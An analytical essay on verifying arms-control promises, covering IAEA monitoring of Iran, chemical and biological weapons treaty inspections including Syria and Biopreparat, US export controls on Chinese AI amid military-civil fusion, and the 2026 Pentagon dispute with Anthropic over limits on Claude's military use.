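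Iran waited a year and then broke the limits one at a time. It enriched uranium beyond 3.67 percent in July 2019, within days of deciding to, and reached 20 percent in January 2021. It ended the additional monitoring that February. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned the agency's board that Iran was refusing access to monitoring equipment and that he was losing confidence in the agency's ability to keep track of the programme. Inspectors had therefore begun to lose sight of parts of it well before any bombing. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

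Iran may have wanted a bomb, or only leverage to regain sanctions relief. It expanded its nuclear program gradually and announced its steps publicly, which suggests bargaining. The size of its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent mattered more to Israel because, whatever Iran's motive was, the growing stock left less time to respond if that motive changed.

### Strikes, sanctions and war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*, 2026). Israel began bombing on the 13th, so the inspectors never went. The United States joined on 22 June. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged the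 three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November 2026 report, describes what followed. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, but in September 2025 it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on how to resume inspections. That month Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions. The JCPOA allowed them to do this without facing a veto in the Security Council, but only until October. According to Castanet, they acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation or accounted for its uranium. Iran then stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement, and formally ended it in November after the agency's board again voted to criticize Iran.

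JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely* reports that by January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attackers had not hit, but none of the three bombed sites. The war that began on 28 February with strikes that killed Khamenei stopped inspections again.

On 17 June President Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would deal with the enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Within a week they disagreed about the timing of inspections. Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board reported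 Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

### What inspectors can see

Since the summer of 2026, inspectors have had access only to Bushehr, the part of the programme that worries other governments least. The IAEA cannot verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent or 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The more enriched stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, which is why Grossi said it could be enough for ten bombs. The IAEA aims to check such material every month but has not done so for about 18 months.

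Grossi thinks most of this uranium is probably still at Isfahan. In WSOC-TV's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026), he says the agency believes that roughly 200 kg is in tunnels there. On 9 June 2025, a satellite photographed a truck entering a tunnel with 18 blue containers, which probably held highly enriched uranium. Later images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrances. Photographs cannot show whether the IAEA's seals are intact or whether anyone has removed material. In November, Grossi told reporters that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it.

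Hidden activity is even harder to assess. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A plant with fewer than 200 centrifuges would be enough if Iran could access its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent (see the table above). However, Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The IAEA's inability to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

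The war has probably made Iran's future intentions more worrying. Pauly warned in March that new leaders might decide Iran should have built a bomb sooner. In November, members of parliament debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

### Did openness help the attackers?

Iran argues that it admitted inspectors and its enemies bombed it anyway. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Iran's ambassador to the agency says that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed plants until it condemned the attacks. In the same remarks, reported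 in Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, he said Iran would not object to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has told its board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran wants a direct condemnation.

The American and Israeli case starts from Iran's record of concealment and its stock of 60 percent uranium. In remarks carried by El Balad's *ترامب*, Trump calls that stock a time bomb he inherited in January 2025 and says Iran refused his offers to negotiate. Israel is small and within range of Iranian missiles, and Iran might need only weeks to make weapons-grade material, so waiting for inspectors to raise the alarm was a serious risk for Israel. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) adds that no clause of the NPT suspends inspections until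 the IAEA makes a political statement, and that transparency is the surest protection against attack.

The legal point is strong, and Grossi also holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The claim that openness protects a state from attack is weaker, since near-daily inspections did not prevent the strikes of June 2025. But the strikes do not clearly show that full openness would fail to protect a state, because Iran had been restricting the inspectors for four years and had not explained the uranium traces.

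Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information about its plants to the United States and Israel. The accusation is unproven, and the attackers did not need inspectors to find their main targets. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, and Western intelligence had watched both for years. Inspectors could still have known useful details, such as which halls were in use and where the uranium was stored. The IAEA also reports to a board that includes the United States, so even its proper work gives some of this information to one of the attackers.

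A new inspection would be dangerous for Iran because inspectors would have to find out what survived and where the uranium is now, the facts an enemy would most want before another attack. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says the request to inspect the damaged plants is probably meant to assess how well American weapons worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). Whatever the IAEA's motives, its findings would help with that assessment. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the war has raised the amount of inspection needed to reassure Iran's rivals and lowered the amount Iran can safely accept.

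Iran refuses inspections to gain bargaining leverage as well as to protect military secrets. It has kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, although it let them visit after the 2025 strikes, and it now makes their return depend on a wider political settlement.

Grossi proposes to start with small technical steps and says his inspectors can take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account. Dilution, which the June memorandum envisaged, would do more to reassure Iran's rivals. If Iran diluted its 60 percent uranium to 3.67 percent, the enrichment work still needed for one bomb would rise from about 62 units to 1,460, and inspectors could confirm the result by measuring it. But Iran would be giving up its main bargaining asset before it knew whether the bombing and sanctions would stop. Iran refuses to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war formally ends, and on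 12 November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal to end it.

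## Chemical and biological plants: one industry inspected, the other not

Nuclear inspectors' work is easier because hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry handles enriched uranium or plutonium. Makers of chemical and biological weapons can use much more ordinary equipment. With some changes, a plant that makes pesticide could make nerve agent, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine could grow them for a weapon. Treaties ban both kinds of weapon, but only the chemical treaty provides for inspections of civilian plants.

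### How the chemical treaty defines a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines a weapon mainly by purpose. A chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine that would count as a weapon if it were put in a bomb.

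This definition also covers chemicals that the treaty does not list. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin once studied as a possible painkiller. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when used to harm people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

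Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also gives them criteria they can measure. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a broad category for plants that make other organic chemicals. The last column shows the OPCW's inspections in 2025.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Yearly amount above which a plant must declare | Inspections |
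|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | Almost none outside research | About 100 grams | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Most of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

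The threshold in the last row is lower because nerve agents contain phosphorus and often fluorine, while mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that already handles these elements would need fewer changes to make a weapon.

Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain declares each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end and sends forecasts for scheduled chemicals two to three months before the year they cover. The OPCW also compares one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. If a company says it makes ink but buys ten times as much thiodiglycol as its ink could contain, the quantity does not fit the stated purpose.

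### Managed access

At the start of a visit, staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant, its safety rules and any restrictions on access, according to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The inspectors then tour the site, question staff and check records against the declaration.

A chemical company can lose a lot by admitting inspectors, because the catalyst or temperature it uses may be worth more to a competitor than the product. Negotiators dealt with this through managed access, a set of techniques that let a host hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Similar techniques are now under discussion for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the rules for the most intrusive inspections. The host may remove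 papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and negotiate the inspectors' route. If it will not open every building, the inspectors may choose some themselves, so the host cannot show them only harmless ones. A host that blocks a view has to offer some other way to answer the inspectors' concern.

Chemical sampling can be just as narrow. Inspectors bring an instrument that separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments, whose masses form a recognisable pattern. Software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. In restricted mode, it reports only matches, so inspectors learn whether a forbidden chemical is present but not what else the company makes.

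Governments and companies worked out these techniques by trying them. In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical treaty with inspections anywhere and at short notice, but it later backed away from that demand, as it did in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Britain staged practice inspections at its own military sites to find out what a host could hide without making the visit useless. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association advised American negotiators and helped to organise trial inspections of commercial plants. Other countries ran their own trials. Records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, list a Spanish report on one from June 1992.

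The companies had their own reasons to help. Western firms had embarrassed the whole industry by supplying Iraq's and Libya's chemical weapons programmes, and companies preferred rules they had helped to write. The treaty also restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it, so American producers had a commercial interest in the United States joining.

### What the inspections miss

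The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which was the usual number before the pandemic. But in March its head warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

These numbers are small for such a large industry. Roughly 4,000 plants in the table's last category are open to inspection. If the OPCW chose 130 at random each year, any one plant would have about a 3 percent chance of a visit in a given year and a 28 percent chance over ten years. In the first section's example, a cheat was deterred only when the chance of detection exceeded 20 percent. The OPCW improves the odds of catching a cheat by favoring plants that could more easily make weapons, but a government that wanted nerve agent would probably make it at a site it had not declared.

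To deal with undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes such a request as uncharted territory, even though by then Syria had repeatedly used chemical weapons while a member of the treaty.

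### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries helped remove and destroy them, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

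Bashar al-Assad's government gave up most of a large chemical arsenal, which would normally be a credible signal, but its declaration was incomplete. Inspectors checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews and raised 26 issues, only 7 of which have been resolved. By October 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Meanwhile, Syrian forces attacked towns with sarin and chlorine, which is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

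For more than a decade the OPCW correctly reported that it could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. It had detected the deception without finding the weapons, and it had little power to punish Syria. Russia repeatedly vetoed action against Syria in the UN Security Council, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, a sanction they had never used before. In the worked example, even catching every cheat did not deter cheating if the penalty was too light.

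Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. The next month Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had seen destroyed since 2014, and in early November its staff identified more equipment probably linked to chemical weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

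A cooperative government can still look guilty, because inspectors can't easily tell whether it destroyed evidence or lost control of it. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria to leave them in place, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. Officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

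The new government's other conduct made the innocent explanation more believable. It has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened places that Assad had kept closed. In July 2026 the OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights for what the organisation's head called "constructive engagement", according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). They rewarded this openness even though 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved.

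### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 uses a similar test of purpose. It bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, but assigns no one to check compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual forms about their laboratories, but many do not send them.

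The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. It thought such weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons and doubted that anyone could verify a ban, so it accepted a quick treaty without inspectors.

The technical doubt was reasonable. Nuclear inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, but this method is poorly suited to microbes because they multiply. A vial with a billion bacteria could fill a 1,000-litre fermenter with a million billion after 20 doublings, or about 20 hours if the bacteria divide once an hour. An operator could remove a vial's worth without leaving a gap in the accounts, or destroy the whole batch before an inspection and grow another within days.

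### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing it, the government set up Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian agency for vaccines, medicines and other biotechnology products but secretly developed weapons for the armed forces. The agency employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of institutes and factories, some of which also made civilian goods.

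The civilian work made the cover hard to disprove. A microbiology institute needs dangerous microbes and secure laboratories to develop vaccines, and a fermentation plant needs large vessels to make antibiotics or pesticides. Several Biopreparat factories were reserve plants, which would switch to weapons production only if war seemed near. In peacetime, an inspector might have found no weapons there. Clues to their military purpose included buildings strengthened against attack and more capacity than the civilian products required.

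Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes.

The visitors found no weapons, but some of the equipment and work was hard to explain as civilian. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they saw chambers suited to testing airborne microbes. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, although the Soviet Union was supposed to keep that virus only at an institute in Moscow. The hosts refused some requests and said the research was defensive. The visitors left convinced there was an offensive programme, but Pasechnik had told them what to look for, and without him they might have accepted the explanations.

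The Soviet experts who visited American sites in December 1991 included Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States the following year. He later wrote that the tour persuaded him that the Americans had no offensive programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying they did.

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits, starting with non-military sites. American and British teams went to several Russian plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to Western ones, including drug plants owned by Pfizer.

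The exchange broke down over the next stage, visits to military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access to Western military sites, and the three governments could not agree on which sites to include or what visitors could do there. Russia's armed forces had reason to keep foreigners out whether or not they were still breaking the treaty, because a visit would have exposed past violations and current defensive work. The talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s without opening Russia's main military biological sites. The exchange had reassured Western governments about some of the civilian factories, but they still doubted the military, which had ordered the weapons.

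### The collapse of the protocol in 2001

Biopreparat and Iraq's secret biological programme persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to the treaty that would have created an organisation like the OPCW. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other facilities. Inspectors would have made short visits to some of these, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site.

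On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said further changes could not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could hide weapons work in a legitimate plant or at an undeclared one. It also argued that inspectors would endanger companies' trade secrets and learn about American defences against biological attack. The main American drug industry association had opposed routine visits for similar reasons.

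European governments and other supporters accepted that inspectors could not guarantee compliance, but argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. A government that cheated would have to maintain a false account for years and keep it consistent with trade records, staff interviews and foreign intelligence. Supporters also cited practice visits in which Britain and other countries had found that managed access could protect company secrets at biological plants. The protocol faced other obstacles besides the American rejection. China, Iran and several developing countries wanted it to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused, and Russia wanted lists and thresholds that others thought would help cheats.

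That September the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ plant in Nevada to find out whether intelligence agencies would notice. The plant made harmless bacteria. It supported the American claim that a small weapons plant would be hard to find, but it also suggested another reason to avoid declarations, since to outsiders a germ plant built for defensive research looks much like one built to make weapons.

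In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The treaty's review conference broke up without agreement, and members have not negotiated a binding inspection system since.

### Talks in 2026

BWC members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification. That year, Russia proposed reopening talks on a binding protocol with lists of microbes, toxins and equipment, according to News.ru. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a text.

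CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), a report from the Geneva meetings, describes modest progress in February. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in August delegates struggled to formally approve wording they had already accepted informally, and that this session also ended with only a procedural report. The group's tenth session is due to open on 7 December 2026. Even if the group agrees on its recommendations, governments would still have to negotiate any inspections.

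The United States has proposed a different approach. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead the development of an AI system to verify the BWC. He gave few technical details. In *The Invisible Inspectors*, a personal newsletter that favours the idea, Malone suggests that AI could search genetic databases, scientific papers, equipment orders and financial records for signs of a weapons programme, and combine the findings with data from environmental sensors.

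Such a system would avoid part of the disclosure problem, because much of this information is already public or in commercial hands. But false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and plants, 5 of which do weapons work, and the system flags 90 percent of the weapons sites and 1 percent of the civilian ones. It would flag about 100 civilian sites and 4 or 5 weapons sites, so only about 4 percent of the flagged sites would be doing weapons work. Somebody would have to visit the flagged sites to tell them apart, and the BWC gives nobody that right. Rivals would also have to trust a system that one of them had built. A jointly run system with open methods might help in choosing which sites to inspect, but it would be a weak substitute for inspections.

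### Why the outcomes differ

Vaynman and Volpe gave chemical and biological technology the same ratings on their two properties, so something else must explain why only the chemical industry is inspected. Quantity is part of the explanation. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and governments can track the ingredients through trade, while a biological programme can start with a vial and keep no large stock.

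A narrow test can also show more at a chemical plant than at a biological one. An ordinary factory has no reason to contain sarin, so a yes-or-no test for it can be close to decisive without revealing anything about the factory's products. Many dangerous microbes occur in nature, and vaccine makers handle them lawfully, so a positive test at a biological plant often proves little. To learn more, inspectors would need to know which strain the plant grows, how much and for whom, and those details are closer to what the company wants to hide. Managed access therefore protects secrets at both kinds of plant, but removes more of the useful evidence at a biological one.

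Commercial secrecy alone explains less of the difference in inspection. Many drug factories already admit OPCW inspectors because they make organic chemicals, and drug companies routinely open their plants to health regulators. Biological samples do pose a greater risk to these companies than chemical ones, since a few stolen cells of a production strain could give a competitor the results of years of work.

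Politics mattered at least as much. When negotiators finished the CWC, the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s were recent, and the chemical industry wanted a treaty. Biological weapons were already illegal, so an inspection system would have added less, and the drug industry lobbied against it. But the biological talks also took place after the Cold War, among mostly the same governments, and the United States ratified the CWC during those talks, in 1997. A different American administration might have accepted the biological protocol in 2001, but the protocol's inspectors would still have had a harder job than the OPCW's.

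## Can the United States or China promise that its AI is civilian?

A rival's trust in a technology also depends on which country has it. Taiwan has long dominated the supply of advanced chips, but this has worried the United States much less than China's technological rise over the past decade. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), uses this contrast to criticise accounts, such as Vaynman and Volpe's, that look only at a technology's own features. Governments also consider the economy around the technology.

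Kot singles out how far private companies in that economy have to follow the government's wishes and how closely its civilian and military industries are tied together, for instance by sharing companies, factories and staff. If a company sells AI services to hospitals and promises not to work for the army, a foreign government has to judge both whether the company means it and whether it could refuse if the army insisted. Kot's theory is that close ties between the two sectors make the host's promises harder to believe in the first place, whereas Vaynman and Volpe's is that wide military and civilian use mainly makes inspections more dangerous for the host.

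### Military-civil fusion in China

Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese state controlled almost the whole economy, and foreign governments saw little point in looking for a civilian part. In the 1980s reformers began converting arms factories to civilian production. By the end of the 1990s, civilian goods made up more than 80 percent of the defence sector's output. The economy became less military, but it became harder to classify individual companies as military or civilian. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, behaved much like a commercial firm and did business with IBM, Cisco and Oracle. In 2005 one of its institutes formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. According to Kot, the venture reportedly made military-grade communications equipment for Chinese and Russian users.

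By then the army increasingly wanted technology that civilian companies had and its own suppliers lacked. In 2007 China's leader, Hu Jintao, called for "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology, capital, staff and facilities between the military and civilian sectors. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016 and in 2017 created a high-level commission to run it. That year's national plan for AI names fusion as one of its core missions and calls for technology to flow in both directions.

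Xi also tightened the state's hold on private business. Regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020, and its founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view. The state holds "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in some technology companies. All this gives outsiders reason to doubt that a company could refuse to work for the army, though it doesn't prove that any particular company does such work.

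Procurement records show that the Chinese military buys from private AI companies. Kot cites a 2021 CSET study of 343 AI contracts that the military published in 2020. Private technology companies made up 61 percent of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified, and two-thirds of those companies were founded since 2010.

The interest has continued with newer systems. A Reuters review of two years of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers, published in the Taipei Times (2025), found that the army and bodies linked to it were seeking to use AI for military planning and for rapid analysis of satellite and drone images. A tender from November 2024 sought robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used AI from DeepSeek, one of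 China's leading developers. Tenders and product launches are good evidence of what an army wants and what companies hope to sell it, but weaker evidence of what soldiers use.

Many Chinese developers also publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the army can use a model without its developer's help or knowledge. So even a developer that has never dealt with the army cannot promise that its model will be used only by civilians.

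### From checking users to restricting a country

For about three decades, American export policy assumed that officials could tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. Kot traces how that assumption rose and fell:

| Date | American policy towards China | Assumption about Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1971 | Near-total trade embargo | All trade helps the army |
| 1996 | Civilian buyers could import computers more than three times as fast as military buyers could without a licence | Exporters can tell the two apart |
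| 2007 | Approve civilian uses but generally refuse those that would directly and significantly help the army | The same, with a list of trusted civilian buyers |
| From 2019 | Add many more companies to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive controlled American goods | Officials can identify the companies that help the army |
| October 2022 | Require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to anyone in China | No promise about the user is reliable enough |

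The older system was permissive. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology, 98 percent of it shipped without a licence. Checking individual companies became harder as suspicion spread. The number of Chinese names on the Entity List for supporting the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. A listed company could also set up a new firm under another name and keep buying until officials noticed.

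The rules of 7 October 2022 covered ordinary commercial chips. The Commerce Department said that China's army used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and that advanced chips would speed up its planning. Kot quotes two export control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who took the rules to mean that Washington saw China's ability to make such chips as a danger, whatever their use. An October 2023 update mentioned military-civil fusion.

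Country-wide rules are harder to evade, but they give China less to gain from being honest. If the United States will refuse chips to Chinese companies whatever inspectors find, China gains almost nothing from being believed, and even a small loss from inspections outweighs that gain. Even a Chinese company with nothing to hide then has little reason to open its records to American officials.

Washington has since moved partly back towards checking users. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which would also have limited chip exports to third countries from which chips might reach China, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Buyers had to show that they had adequate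 security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes. Chinese companies had not become visibly more independent of the state in the meantime, so commercial and diplomatic aims must explain much of the change.

### How much fusion has happened

American officials and analysts often describe China's military-civil fusion as if it were complete. *Red Lines (2026)*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the military and private business. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says Beijing's centralised system lets it fold civilian AI companies directly into its army's modernisation.

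The official figure Kot cites is much lower, with fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies taking part in military development or production in 2016. This is compatible with the CSET finding, because a small part of the industry can supply most of an army's AI. CSET's 61 percent amounts to about 166 companies, which would be roughly 3 percent of the industry if China had 5,000 AI companies. The rest might still have to help if the government asked, so the low figure is better evidence about present use than about future use.

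A national strategy for getting companies and the army to cooperate can be a sign that their ties are weak, since a government has less need to order cooperation that already happens. Kot cites the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung, who finds that the American system for drawing on private technology is larger and more mature than China's, and that public and private institutions are more deeply integrated in the United States. Chinese planners studied the American system closely and used it as a model.

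Accusations against individual companies are also hard to prove in public. The Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies but removed it after Xiaomi sued. Kot reports that some analysts think the Pentagon backed down to avoid revealing classified intelligence in court. So the disclosure problem can affect the accuser as well as the accused, as it does when a government considers requesting a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

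Kot's causal argument is weaker than his history. He expects American controls to tighten as China's civilian and military industries grow closer, but under Hu and his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, the industries grew closer while the controls loosened. He argues that this happened because Western observers expected China to become more liberal, and because European and other suppliers would have sold the technology anyway. In the 1980s, when the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, it sold China torpedoes and artillery radar, and the difference between civilian and military buyers hardly mattered.

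Hostility might therefore explain both the export controls and the belief that Chinese companies cannot be trusted. Kot acknowledges this and suggests comparing two periods of equal hostility in which the ties between companies and the army differed, though he doubts that such periods exist. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 dissertation at Columbia University, proposes another explanation for the timing of the controls. Governments often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, and Xiao argues that the United States restricted chip exports because China was close to making its own chips. A more convincing promise of civilian use would not have changed that calculation.

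Kot's evidence still helps explain how American officials think. They cited military-civil fusion in their rules and when explaining why they put 175 Chinese companies on the Entity List. Whether or not fusion caused the controls, it gave officials a reason to disregard assurances from companies that might have been telling the truth.

### Anthropic's two limits

Kot did not apply his test to the United States in detail. American AI companies also work closely with the armed forces, and the main difference from Chinese companies is supposed to be that they can refuse. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, showed what a refusal could achieve.

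The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits in practice. In July 2025, while they were in force, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

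That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

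Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin later observed, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

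WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. His statement was what game theorists call cheap talk, because it lacked the binding force that limits in the contract would have had, at least in the Pentagon's dealings with one company. If the statement was true, those limits would have barely restricted current operations.

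But the refusal does not prove that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, because a government with no such plans might still refuse to sign. It might need the option against a future enemy, or worry that the next supplier would demand wider limits. Thayer (2026) makes the second kind of argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a company supplying technology critical to military missions should not keep control over its lawful uses.

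Anthropic held to its limits, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon also cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

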